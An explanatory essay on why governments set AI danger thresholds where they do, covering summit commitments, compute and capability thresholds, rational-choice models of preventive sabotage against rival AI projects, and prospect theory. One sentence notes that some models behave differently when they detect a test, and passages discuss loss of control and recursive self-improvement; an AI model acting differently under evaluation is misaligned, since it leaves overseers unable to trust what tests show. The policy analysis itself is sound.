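# Why governments set their AI danger thresholds where they do

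## What is an AI danger threshold?

An AI danger threshold is the point at which a government treats an AI capability, or the risk from it, as intolerable unless someone acts. The government lets developers keep building and selling better systems until they pass that point, after which it may demand tests, block a release, cut off exports or threaten a rival. Governments first agreed to work on shared thresholds in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. There, 16 companies also signed promises about "frontier" models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), AGORA's archive copy of those promises, requires each company to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and then check whether its models have breached them.

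Part of that task is measurement. An evaluator can give two groups of biology students the same laboratory exercise, let one group use the model, and count how many in each group finish. If 10% finish without the model and 25% finish with it, the model has raised the completion rate by 15 percentage points. Somebody still has to decide whether that is too much, which means judging which harms are severe, which safeguards are adequate and how much remaining risk to accept for a useful product. The word "deemed" doesn't specify who decides. In Seoul it was the companies, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", according to the UK government's press release.

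In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper from the University of California, Berkeley, Raman, Madkour and colleagues note that capability tests can include a tolerance for risk that no one has stated. Whoever picks the score at which a model fails has chosen how much danger to accept, even if the choice looks like a technical setting. The researchers ask for "good, not perfect" thresholds, set openly and early, with a margin of safety for what the tests miss.

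### Compute, capability and risk

Written thresholds mostly use one of three yardsticks.

A compute threshold is a set number of calculations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). If training a model takes more than that number, extra duties apply to its developer. The European Union's AI Act works partly this way. Developers can estimate how much compute a model will need before training starts, which lets a regulator step in early. But as training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with fewer calculations, so a dangerous model may fall below the threshold.

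A capability threshold depends on what the finished model can do, such as give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. This relates more directly to the harm, but it requires good tests, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

A risk threshold combines the probability of a harm with its size. A government might decide, for instance, to accept no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an AI-assisted attack that kills a thousand people. Unlike the other two kinds of threshold, a risk threshold takes safeguards into account. A model that could help someone make a weapon might cross a capability threshold but stay well below a risk threshold if only a few vetted laboratories can use it.

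Governments ultimately care about risk, and Raman and colleagues cite other researchers who want thresholds to rest mainly on it. They also explain that risk estimates rarely give a clear answer, because estimates for rare or unprecedented catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and may produce only a wide range. If some experts put the yearly chance of catastrophe at one in 100,000 and others at one in 100, the invented limit of one in 10,000 falls between their estimates, and the official ruling on the model has to fall back on judgement. In practice, regulators therefore tend to use compute as a first filter and capability as an imperfect stand-in for risk.

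People use thresholds to set red lines and to make if-then commitments. A red line is a limit that someone declares and tells others not to cross, with or without a stated penalty, such as "no AI system may launch a nuclear weapon by itself". An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated measure oneself if a stated capability or risk appears. The Seoul companies made one when they undertook not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Both red lines and if-then commitments can use any of the three yardsticks.

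### Thresholds at home and thresholds for rivals

A government's AI danger threshold depends on whose AI it is worried about. A domestic threshold applies to developers under the government's own law. It mostly reflects fears of accidents, criminal misuse and harm to citizens, and the government can enforce it with inspectors, courts and fines. A rival threshold applies to another state's progress. It reflects fears of attack, coercion or falling permanently behind, and the government has to rely on cruder tools such as export controls, threats and sabotage.

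The same capability can therefore seem useful at home and dangerous abroad. For example, a model that finds software flaws helps a government repair its own power grid, but would help an enemy switch it off. The two kinds of threshold also conflict, since a strict rule at home may slow the country's own companies while a rival's companies continue.

Political scientists have an old formula for the rival case. In 1958 J. David Singer, an American scholar of international conflict, published an article on the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union called "Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma". Threat perception is a decision-maker's judgement that another actor may cause serious harm, as distinct from the actual danger. Singer wrote it as a product:

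perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Capability and hostile intent are both estimates, and officials can get either one wrong. In an example with invented numbers, a government scores capability from 0 to 10 and hostile intent from 0 to 1, then multiplies them to get the threat. It is watching three foreign states that hold the same model, which can break into power-grid software and scores 8 for capability. The government regards any threat above 3 as intolerable.

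| Who holds the model | Estimated capability | Estimated intent | Perceived threat | Highest capability the government will tolerate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An ally | 8 | 0.05 | 0.4 | No limit on this scale |
| A neutral state | 8 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 10 |
| A rival | 8 | 0.6 | 4.8 | 5 |

The last column is the limit of 3 divided by estimated intent. The government tolerates the model when the ally or the neutral state has it, but not when the rival does. One more point of capability adds 0.05 to the threat from the ally and 0.6, twelve times as much, to the threat from the rival. If a border clash leads officials to raise their estimate of the neutral state's intent from 0.3 to 0.6, the perceived threat doubles to 4.8 and the capability they will tolerate falls from 10 to 5, even though nobody's model has improved.

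Singer had armies and missiles in mind, so applying the formula to AI is an inference. It seems reasonable for deliberate attacks but works badly for accidents. If a company releases an unsafe model by mistake, or a rival loses control of its own system, there is no hostile intent, and the formula would put the threat at zero however large the damage. For those cases, something like the odds of failure has to replace intent. A government that thinks about AI only as a weapon will tend to leave accidents out.

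### What campaigners, experts and the UN have asked for

The most direct request for shared limits was the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which a group of organisations launched in September 2025, around the time of the UN General Assembly. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on enforceable limits for AI uses, capabilities and behaviours that pose unacceptable risks.

One of the organisers, a non-profit group called The Future Society, then tried to find out what such limits might contain. On 4 December 2025, at a meeting in London known as the Athens Roundtable, it put 76 experts from 16 countries into closed-door discussion groups. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* lists the seven areas that emerged:

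- large-scale manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety
- loss of control over AI systems
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities
- autonomous control of critical infrastructure
- lethal autonomous weapons and military escalation
- human rights and justice

The organisers note that the specific red lines under these headings had notable support but not full consensus. Lines were much harder to place in some areas than in others. For biological and chemical weapons, several participants wanted to build on existing treaties, which already forbid the weapons. For manipulation, the groups struggled to define how much influence is "material" and to prove that an AI system had caused a particular psychological harm.

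Setting a limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own successors, was even harder. Some participants favoured an outright ban on systems that update themselves without human involvement. Others pointed out that companies already use AI to help train AI, and that this process has no natural stopping point. Any limit will therefore look arbitrary to whoever has to obey it. The experts also expected governments to claim national security exemptions, on the grounds that winning a race against an adversary serves everyone. Many warned that red lines would be merely symbolic without a technical way to check compliance.

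Ten months later the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, asked for a limit in this difficult area. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) called on countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers have made it safe. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had already urged the same. The demand avoids the problem of choosing an arbitrary number by shifting the burden of proof, so developers hold back until someone shows that continuing is safe. It doesn't specify how much self-improvement the limit would still permit or what would count as evidence of safety.

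On 23 November 2026, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to begin talks on a framework for managing AI risk, which would be broader and less precise than a danger threshold. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and independent evaluation of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He wants states to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), though he leaves office at the end of December.

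The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on "common baselines" for frontier systems, but he did not specify any. He was far more specific about weapons. In Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he insists that humans alone must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and repeats his call for a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. These are limits on how people may use AI, which are much easier to define than limits on how capable a model may become.

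### What governments have adopted

Governments have not adopted a shared threshold for frontier AI, but have mostly promised to work on one. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed in Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds and to decide when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without safeguards. They planned to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France in early 2025.

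In September 2026 the leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The United States and China did not sign. The signatories asked UN members to explore an international institution that could, among other things, "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This resembles an if-then commitment, but the signatories did not define the thresholds, and the only consequence of crossing one would be a meeting.

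A second text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), followed on 9 November. The version on the Dutch government's website lists nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, as signatories. Two weeks later the French president, Emmanuel Macron, put the number at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating models and arrangements for sharing news of serious incidents. The companies also commit to mechanisms for shutting their models down, including during training. This is the most concrete promise in the declaration, but the text doesn't set a level of capability or risk at which anyone must use the mechanisms.

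Some jurisdictions have binding thresholds. The EU's AI Act sets a compute threshold and also bans certain uses, such as social scoring. The United States had a compute threshold in an executive order that President Joe Biden signed in 2023.

Governments' disagreement over AI danger does not reflect a lack of attention. At the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Ignorance doesn't seem to fully explain the disagreement either. The UN now has an independent scientific panel meant to give every country the same evidence on AI. Some governments can test advanced models themselves and many cannot, but this difference does not closely match their positions on the risk. The United States is home to several of the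 leading developers, yet in September 2026 President Donald Trump was playing down the risk, as CNA reported in *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026). That same month he brought together AI executives to sign an agreement that focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The leaders who wanted an international institution published their appeal within days of his remarks.

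A single government can also change its threshold when the evidence hasn't changed. On 20 January 2025, the day he took office, Trump rescinded Biden's executive order, which ended the American compute threshold. His administration had the same evidence about the safety of large models as Biden's but reached a different conclusion about how much risk the country should accept. This wasn't necessarily irrational, because two governments can agree on the size of a risk and still disagree about how much to give up to avoid it.

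## Where would a government draw the line by weighing costs and odds?

Singer's formula measures how threatening a rival looks, but leaves out what a government could do about the threat and what it would lose by acting. Many economists and scholars of war include both. They assume that a government weighs the odds and acts when it expects to prevent more losses than it incurs. Cabinets seldom write down such calculations, but the account can still be right if their choices change as the calculations would predict, for instance if they become more willing to act when they would lose less by acting. Any psychological explanation has to account for governments' choices better than this one does, because a government that looks panicky or complacent may simply face unusual potential losses.

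### A rule for when to act

Suppose a rival state is running a large AI project. Let q be the chance that the project gives the rival a decisive advantage, and L the loss to the government if it does. Let s be the chance that action, such as sabotage or a strike, stops the project, and C the cost of acting, including any retaliation.

If the government does nothing, it expects to lose qL. If it acts, it pays C for certain and still suffers the loss when the action fails, which adds q(1 − s)L. Acting is cheaper when C + q(1 − s)L is less than qL. Taking q(1 − s)L from both sides leaves C < qsL, so the government should

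act when q > C / (sL)

The right-hand side is the government's rival threshold. With the invented values C = 20, L = 100 and s = 0.5, it equals 20/50, or 0.4.

| What changes | C | L | s | Act when q is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 20 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Action costs half as much | 10 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Action costs twice as much | 40 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The loss would be twice as large | 20 | 200 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
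| Action works more often | 20 | 100 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Action works less often | 20 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.8 |

If s falls to 0.2, the threshold reaches 1, so the government should tolerate the project however dangerous it looks. Its inaction is therefore poor evidence that officials feel safe.

C includes the risk that a strike leads to nuclear war. Suppose a strike costs 5 in money and diplomacy and has a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war, which the government counts as a loss of 1,500. Then C is 5 + 15, or 20. If the chance is 2%, C rises to 35 and the threshold rises to 0.7. The danger that the government should tolerate nearly doubles, even though nobody can measure the difference between a 1% and a 2% chance of nuclear war.

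The rule also permits many needless attacks. If officials' odds are accurate, six in ten of the projects they attack right at a threshold of 0.4 would never have brought dominance. More effective weapons increase that share. At an s of 0.8, the threshold drops to 0.25, and three in four attacks right at the threshold are needless.

A government weighing costs and odds would also consider waiting. Suppose q is 0.45, just past the threshold. Acting now saves an expected 22.5 and costs 20, for an expected gain of 2.5. If the government can wait a year, learn whether the project will succeed, and act only if it will, the expected gain is 0.45 × (50 − 20), or 13.5. Waiting is better unless the delay cuts s from 0.5 to about 0.26 or less. So in its strongest form, the account predicts attacks mainly when officials believe they are losing their chance to stop a project.

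The same calculation applies to a domestic threshold. Blocking a company's release doesn't provoke a foreign military response, and it usually succeeds. If C is 5 and s is 1, a government should step in once the odds reach one in twenty. C is higher, though, if officials think that holding back their own companies would let a rival take the lead.

### Why rivals can't simply make a deal

The rule treats the rival's project as fixed, but the two governments could negotiate. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the American political scientist James Fearon asked why states ever fight, since war is destructive and there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer. One of his explanations is a commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep a deal it makes while weak.

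*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows when this leads to war. In an example loosely based on its model, two states are dividing something worth 100 a year, such as territory or influence. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning a war today but will have only a 30% chance next year, because its rival is growing so fast. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of the prize, and the winner would keep the rest.

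If the declining state fights now, it can expect 70% of 80, or 56 a year. If it waits, the rival will soon be able to expect 56 a year from fighting, and will demand at least that much. The declining state is then left with at most 44.

A permanent split of 60 to 40 in the declining state's favour would be better for both than a war today, from which the declining state can expect 56 a year and the rival 24. But both governments can see that the rival would break this agreement next year, when it could get 56 a year by fighting. The rival could offer the whole 100 this year as compensation, but that isn't enough. If the declining state values each year's gains at 90% of the previous year's, 100 this year and 44 a year after that is worth the same to it as about 50 a year, less than it can expect from a war today.

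The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose the same shift takes four years, at ten percentage points a year. The rival could give up the whole prize for four years and start taking its 56 only when it was strong. That arrangement would be worth about 63 a year to the declining state, so peace can hold, and in each of those years the rival also does better by waiting than by fighting. Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power in a single period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side has received what it could secure by force. In the example, the surplus is 20 a year, while on the same scale the sudden shift is worth about 26 and the first step of the gradual shift about 5.

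In this account, both states read each other's intentions correctly, and the declining state may not expect an attack. Fearon writes that "it fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. L can therefore be very large even for a government that is confident its rival will never invade.

Fearon's example is July 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, partly because a stronger Russia could press harder in the Balkans and destabilise Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint there, but the promise was so clearly unenforceable that there was little point in making it. This reasoning made German leaders more willing to risk war, though Fearon doesn't claim that it caused the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

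A rising state can sometimes avoid a preventive war by giving away part of what makes it strong. European powers that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains, and Fearon interprets this practice as a way to remove the motive for preventive war. The AI equivalent would presumably be sharing chips or models with the state that is falling behind, though this is an inference from his argument. A government might find sharing them as hard to accept as the risk it is meant to reduce.

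Powell also explains why a state may prefer to fight even without a sudden shift, if deterring its rival forever would cost more than the expected cost of removing the threat. For a government that spends heavily every year to stay level in AI, stopping the rival's project would save some of that money, which lowers the effective C.

### When the rival's investment is hidden

The example assumes that power shifts on a timetable everyone knows, but states choose whether to pursue AI projects and can conceal at least some of what they are doing. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models a state's decision whether to invest in military strength. When its adversary can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing, and there is peace. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to present its new strength as an accomplished fact.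 The adversary knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

A government can therefore cross its threshold because it loses confidence that it would notice a rival's project in time, even if it has learned nothing new about the project itself.

Uncertainty can also make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that have to estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities, as real governments do. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but less often than in models where states know what is coming. The two results are compatible because they concern different unknowns. A government that doubts whether a lead will ever turn into power has a reason to wait, but it may have a reason to hurry if it can't tell whether its rival is secretly building something.

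### Sabotage as the default

The best-known application to AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, a safety researcher; Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They predict that states will sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, and they call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. The bid they have in mind is a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

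They argue that a rival close to superintelligence is dangerous whatever happens next. If it loses control of the system, everyone's survival is at risk, and if it keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. In the rule, the two chances add up. A government that sees a 25% chance of dominance and a separate 20% chance of lost control faces a combined 45%, which is above the threshold of 0.4 although neither danger would be enough alone. (This counts both losses as 100.)

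Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of possible responses. It starts with espionage, then covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with training data or hackers quietly degrade a training run. The next steps are, in order, open cyberattacks on power plants or cooling systems, physical attacks on data centres, and wider hostilities. The rule can cover all of these responses if each has its own C and s. The values here are invented, with L set at 100.

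| Response | C | s | Better than nothing when q is above | Best of the three when q is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covert sabotage | 2 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| Open cyberattack | 12 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.50 to 0.94 |
| Strike on data centres | 45 | 0.75 | 0.60 | above 0.94 |

A strike beats doing nothing once q passes 0.6, but it beats a cyberattack only when dominance is nearly certain. On these numbers, a government weighing costs and odds would turn to cyberattacks early and almost never to strikes. That fits the view of Hendrycks and colleagues that physical attacks are "likely unnecessary".

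They think the standoff already exists, because large AI projects are hard to protect. Building a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in. If rivals can see enough of each other's projects, the threat should work without anyone carrying it out, as in the open version of Debs and Monteiro's model.

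To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tell each other how their responses would escalate and to build large data centres far from cities. They also propose inspections to distinguish projects meant to achieve dominance from ordinary AI services. Without inspections, a government that feared a secret training run might attack data centres that were only serving customers.

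Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, had already reached a similar conclusion by accepting two assumptions behind the case for an American race to superintelligence. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and the second is that governments understand this. If both are true, America's rivals have good reason to attack the project before it is finished. They would hold back only if they didn't grasp its importance, didn't know about it or expected to win the race themselves. Katzke and Futerman assume the decisive advantage for the sake of argument. They say it would require AI to bring an extremely rapid jump in military power and also undermine nuclear deterrence.

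Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, doubts both the jump and the threat. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. That would make s very low for a conventional attack and C enormous for a nuclear one. He also sees no obvious point at which a government should attack, so each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity and might start a war by mistake.

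The objection about targets is strong against air strikes but weaker against covert sabotage, where one well-placed insider might be enough to spoil a training run. The missing trigger is a problem for every rung of the ladder, because under the rule a government should act when q reaches 0.4, and it has no way to measure q.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with years between a discovery and its practical use. If he is right, the shift in power resembles the four-year version of the example more than the one-year version, and bargaining is much more likely to succeed. He recommends that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each make its own society more resilient.

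### How likely is an attack?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three scenarios in which states might go to war over artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. They conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's.

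This is surprising, since the state without AGI has more to fear, but the commitment problem offers one explanation. A state with a monopoly on AGI can only lose relative power as others catch up, like Fearon's declining state. It may also have better tools. If AGI-designed cyberattacks cut its C to 10 and raised its s to 0.8, its threshold would fall from 0.4 to 0.125. It would also know that AGI works, having built it.

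If they are right, the most dangerous period might come after the first country succeeds, when its government decides how much progress by other countries it will tolerate.

### Can reassurance keep rivals below the threshold?

A state that expects to lead in AI can try to change its rivals' calculations about whether to attack. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling". They are unsure that AI could ever give one country a lasting advantage over all others, but they worry that rivals may believe it could, and that this belief alone might lead to an attack.

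The United States may not need to reassure its rivals completely, which would be very difficult. Rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to trample them. Suppose a rival puts the first two chances at 80% each, so that q is 0.64. If it also sees an 80% chance of being trampled, its expected loss is 80. With C at 20 and s at 0.5, its threshold is 0.5, which is below q, so it should attack. If American promises and safeguards lower the chance of trampling to 60%, the expected loss falls to 60 and the threshold rises to 0.67. That is just above q, so the rival no longer gains by attacking, even though it is still badly frightened.

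Patell and Guest identify two obstacles that grow out of the commitment problem. One, the power-shift problem, is that a promise has to hold in a future where the United States is far stronger. A government that would lose 10 in reputation by breaking its word has reason to keep it if cheating would gain it 5, but not if cheating would gain it 100. American voters also might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit.

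The type-shift problem is that intentions change. New officials take over, and existing ones may become more aggressive as they get closer to dominance. Even a rival with proof that today's American leaders mean no harm might therefore still fear what they or their successors would do with overwhelming power.

Stronger commitments would make trampling difficult or impossible, whatever a future government wanted. Patell and Guest discuss AI systems with built-in rules about respecting other countries' sovereignty, and hardware that prevents systems from acquiring certain capabilities. They regard some of their other options as speculative because they depend on technology that does not yet exist. Reassuring rivals would be somewhat easier if they expected to catch up eventually, because they would need reassurance only until then.

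### The numbers nobody has

All of this assumes that governments see the danger coming. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that they will. The three risks in the title are that a rival wins the race, that the race causes a war and that people lose control of the AI. They argue that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no concrete evidence of it and no experience with it.

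In the rule's terms, officials put q close to zero whatever its true value. Rendall and colleagues point out that this complacency may reduce the risk of a preventive war while leading states to underestimate the risk of losing control. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they expect this restraint to weaken if it becomes clear that a rival's AI is rapidly improving itself, and they think AI coding agents may already be an early stage of that process. On this view, a government could go very quickly from ignoring the danger to finding it intolerable, leaving little time for reassurance.

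The RAND research on preventive attack presents experts with an awkward dilemma, according to the newsletter Import AI. They can explain to policymakers how much powerful AI might change the world, which may make an attack more likely, or they can say little and hope that the AI brings stability when it arrives.

Beliefs also affect how much danger a government accepts from its own projects. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a more than 10% chance of losing control if the alternative seemed to be falling behind a rival. Either attitude can follow from the rule, depending on how bad falling behind is compared with losing control. If it is half as bad, a government should gamble at any risk below 50%,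 assuming the gamble otherwise leads to safety. If it is a thousandth as bad, the limit is 0.1%.

This flexibility is a weakness, because an analyst can explain almost any decision afterwards by choosing a suitable q and L. Formal models usually take such beliefs as given. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), for example, makes each country's choice depend on the perceived benefit of being first and the perceived risk of hurrying, and assumes that both countries perceive these in the same way. Specialists do not, and Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors' estimates of preventive conflict at the high extreme and Burdette and Demelash's at the low extreme.

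Officials also may not revise their beliefs as a careful gambler would. If a state holds firm in a crisis, its opponent should sometimes conclude that it had underestimated the state's military strength. Fearon wrote in 1995 that he knew of no clear case of leaders reasoning this way, although they often changed their minds about an adversary's willingness to fight.

The calculating account is still testable if the analyst fixes the beliefs in advance. Under this account, a government's threshold should move when C or s changes, or when new evidence changes q or L. It should not move when officials merely describe the same outcome as a loss instead of a missed gain, or when a vivid incident gives them no new information.

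## How does a government's starting point change what it finds intolerable?

According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point and give losses more weight. If officials do the same, a three-month lead over a rival can look like a gain to a government that had no lead before and a loss to one that used to lead by twelve months. A government that weighs costs and odds should value the lead the same in both cases. But if officials judge by a reference point, a danger threshold can move when they change what they compare the present with, even though the costs and odds haven't changed.

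Kahneman and Tversky based prospect theory on how individuals choose between simple gambles. Political scientists have since tested it on a decision for war, on trade disputes and on members of parliament. None of these studies is about AI, so applying the theory to AI thresholds is an inference.

### How prospect theory works

The usual numbers for loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, come from Tversky and Kahneman's *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992). Over three one-hour sessions, 25 graduate students chose on a computer between gambles and certain amounts of money. They also said which coin tosses they would accept. If they could lose $100 on a toss, they typically wanted a win to pay $202.

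The students also showed diminishing sensitivity, meaning that each extra dollar mattered less the further it was from the reference point. Going from no loss to a $100 loss hurts more than going from a $100 loss to a $200 loss. So someone who must either lose $100 for certain or take an even chance of losing $200 will often gamble, because the second $100 adds less pain than the first. With gains, the same tendency makes people cautious, because the second $100 adds less pleasure than the first.

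Tversky and Kahneman fitted a formula to these choices, in which x is the change from the reference point and is negative for a loss:

value of a gain = x^0.88

value of a loss = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88

The 2.25 represents loss aversion, and the exponent of 0.88 represents diminishing sensitivity, so doubling a loss makes it feel only about 1.84 times as bad.

People also tend to give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, as the students' typical answers show.

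| Gamble | Average result | Certain amount the students treated as equal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% chance of winning $100 | Win $5 | Win $14 |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | Win $95 | Win $78 |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | Lose $5 | Lose $8 |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | Lose $95 | Lose $84 |

A student facing a probable loss would pay at most $84 to avoid it, and would rather take the chance than pay more. To avoid an improbable loss, the student would pay more than the expected loss. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four patterns. However, Oliver (2018) notes that researchers have seldom tested the full set of patterns and that their results for money are mixed. His own experiments gave it qualified support.

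How a government weighs small chances matters when it is considering an attack on a nuclear-armed rival. In the earlier example, a strike had a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war. The war counted as a loss of 1,500, so the risk added 15 to the expected loss from striking. On Tversky and Kahneman's formula, a 1% chance of a loss counts as about 4%. The risk would then add about 60, which raises the total from 20 to about 65 and pushes the threshold above 1, so the government would never strike. But Tversky and Kahneman also warn that people sometimes ignore very small chances. If officials treated the 1% as zero, the total would be 5, and they would strike once the chance of rival dominance passed 10%. The theory doesn't predict which of these mistakes a cabinet would make.

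### A shrinking lead

Suppose a country is 12 months ahead of its nearest rival in AI, and the lead falls to 3 months. Officials who take the 12-month lead as their reference point see a loss of 9 months:

−2.25 × 9^0.88 = −15.6

Officials who take parity with the rival as their reference point still see a gain, but a smaller one. Its value falls by 6.3, from 8.9 (12^0.88) to 2.6 (3^0.88).

The two groups received the same news, but it feels about two and a half times as bad to the first group. If both found any change worse than −10 intolerable, only the first would demand action.

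Suppose the government can either accept the three-month lead or sabotage the rival's project. Sabotage has an even chance of preserving the full 12-month lead. If it fails, the rival retaliates and the country ends up 7 months behind, a loss of 19 months from where it started. The average loss from sabotage is 9.5 months, so accepting the sure loss of 9 is slightly better.

Officials who judge from the 12-month lead, though, value the sure loss at −15.6 and the gamble at half of −2.25 × 19^0.88, or −15.0, so they prefer to gamble on sabotage. Including the misjudged probabilities strengthens this preference, because they treat an even chance of a loss as only about 45%, which raises the gamble's value to −13.6. With this adjustment, they would still gamble if failure meant losing 22 months.

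Officials who measure gains and losses from parity make the opposite choice and accept a sure lead of 3 months, which they value at +2.6. Sabotage would give them an even chance of being 12 months ahead or 7 months behind. They value those outcomes at +8.9 and −12.5, for an average of −1.8.

Both groups agree on every probability and on how many months of lead are at stake, yet one crosses its rival threshold and the other doesn't. A government that only weighed harms and their odds could not behave like this. The numbers only illustrate the theory. They come from students' choices between sums of money, not from data on any government, and nobody knows whether officials feel the loss of a month's lead in the same way.

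### Choosing the starting point

Much depends on the reference point, but Tversky and Kahneman said in 1992 that there was no formal theory of how people choose it. Jack Levy explains in his 1997 review, *Prospect Theory, Rational Choice, and International Relations*, that people usually take their current position as the reference point when the situation is stable. When it keeps changing, as it does in AI, they may instead use an expectation, an aspiration or a comparison with others.

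A three-month lead can therefore look very different to officials in the same building.

| What officials compare with | Reference point | Change they see | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The status quo | 3 months ahead | None | 0 |
| The rival's position | Level | Gain of 3 | +2.6 |
| A recent peak | 12 months ahead | Loss of 9 | −15.6 |
| An aspiration | 24 months ahead | Loss of 21 | −32.8 |

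Levy points out that loss aversion makes people cling to their reference point, which may differ from the status quo. Officials who are satisfied with the present use it as their reference point, so loss aversion makes them cautious. But if they think they ought to be 24 months ahead of a rival and aren't, they already see themselves as losing and have a reason to take risks, even if the rival has done nothing new. Officials who felt threatened before the AI race began may be in a similar position.

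Timing affects domestic thresholds too, if the theory applies to them. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and businesses already use imposes a loss, while blocking one before its release only makes the public forgo a gain, so a government may tolerate more danger from a model already in use. By the same logic, a regulator who wants a strict limit should set it early. Written rules can also set the reference point by naming a baseline, such as what people can already do without AI.

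Levy derives a related hypothesis that a state can more easily deter an adversary from doing something than make it undo what it has done. There are also reasons to expect this apart from psychology, such as the embarrassment of backing down in public. Still, the hypothesis suggests that a state would find it easier to forgo a dangerous AI capability than to dismantle one.

### How both sides can feel like defenders

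People seem to get used to gains much faster than to losses. In laboratory experiments, people who have just received an object already treat it as theirs, typically asking about twice as much to sell it as others will pay to buy it. After a loss, Levy explains, people tend to keep comparing their position with what they had before and take risks to get back to it.

If states behave this way, a change in the AI race can leave both rivals feeling that they have lost. Suppose again that the leader's advantage falls from 12 months to 3. The leader's officials still regard 12 months as normal, while officials in the country that caught up have already adjusted to the 3-month gap and regard it as theirs to keep. The leader then tightens its export controls on AI chips, and the gap widens to 7.5 months. Each government is now 4.5 months short of its own reference point and feels that loss as −8.5,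 even though in months alone one side's gain cancels the other's loss.

The leader thinks it is recovering what it lost, while the other government thinks it is protecting what it has. Levy expects states to take excessive risks to do either. Each side may therefore sincerely see its own actions as defensive and the other's as aggressive.

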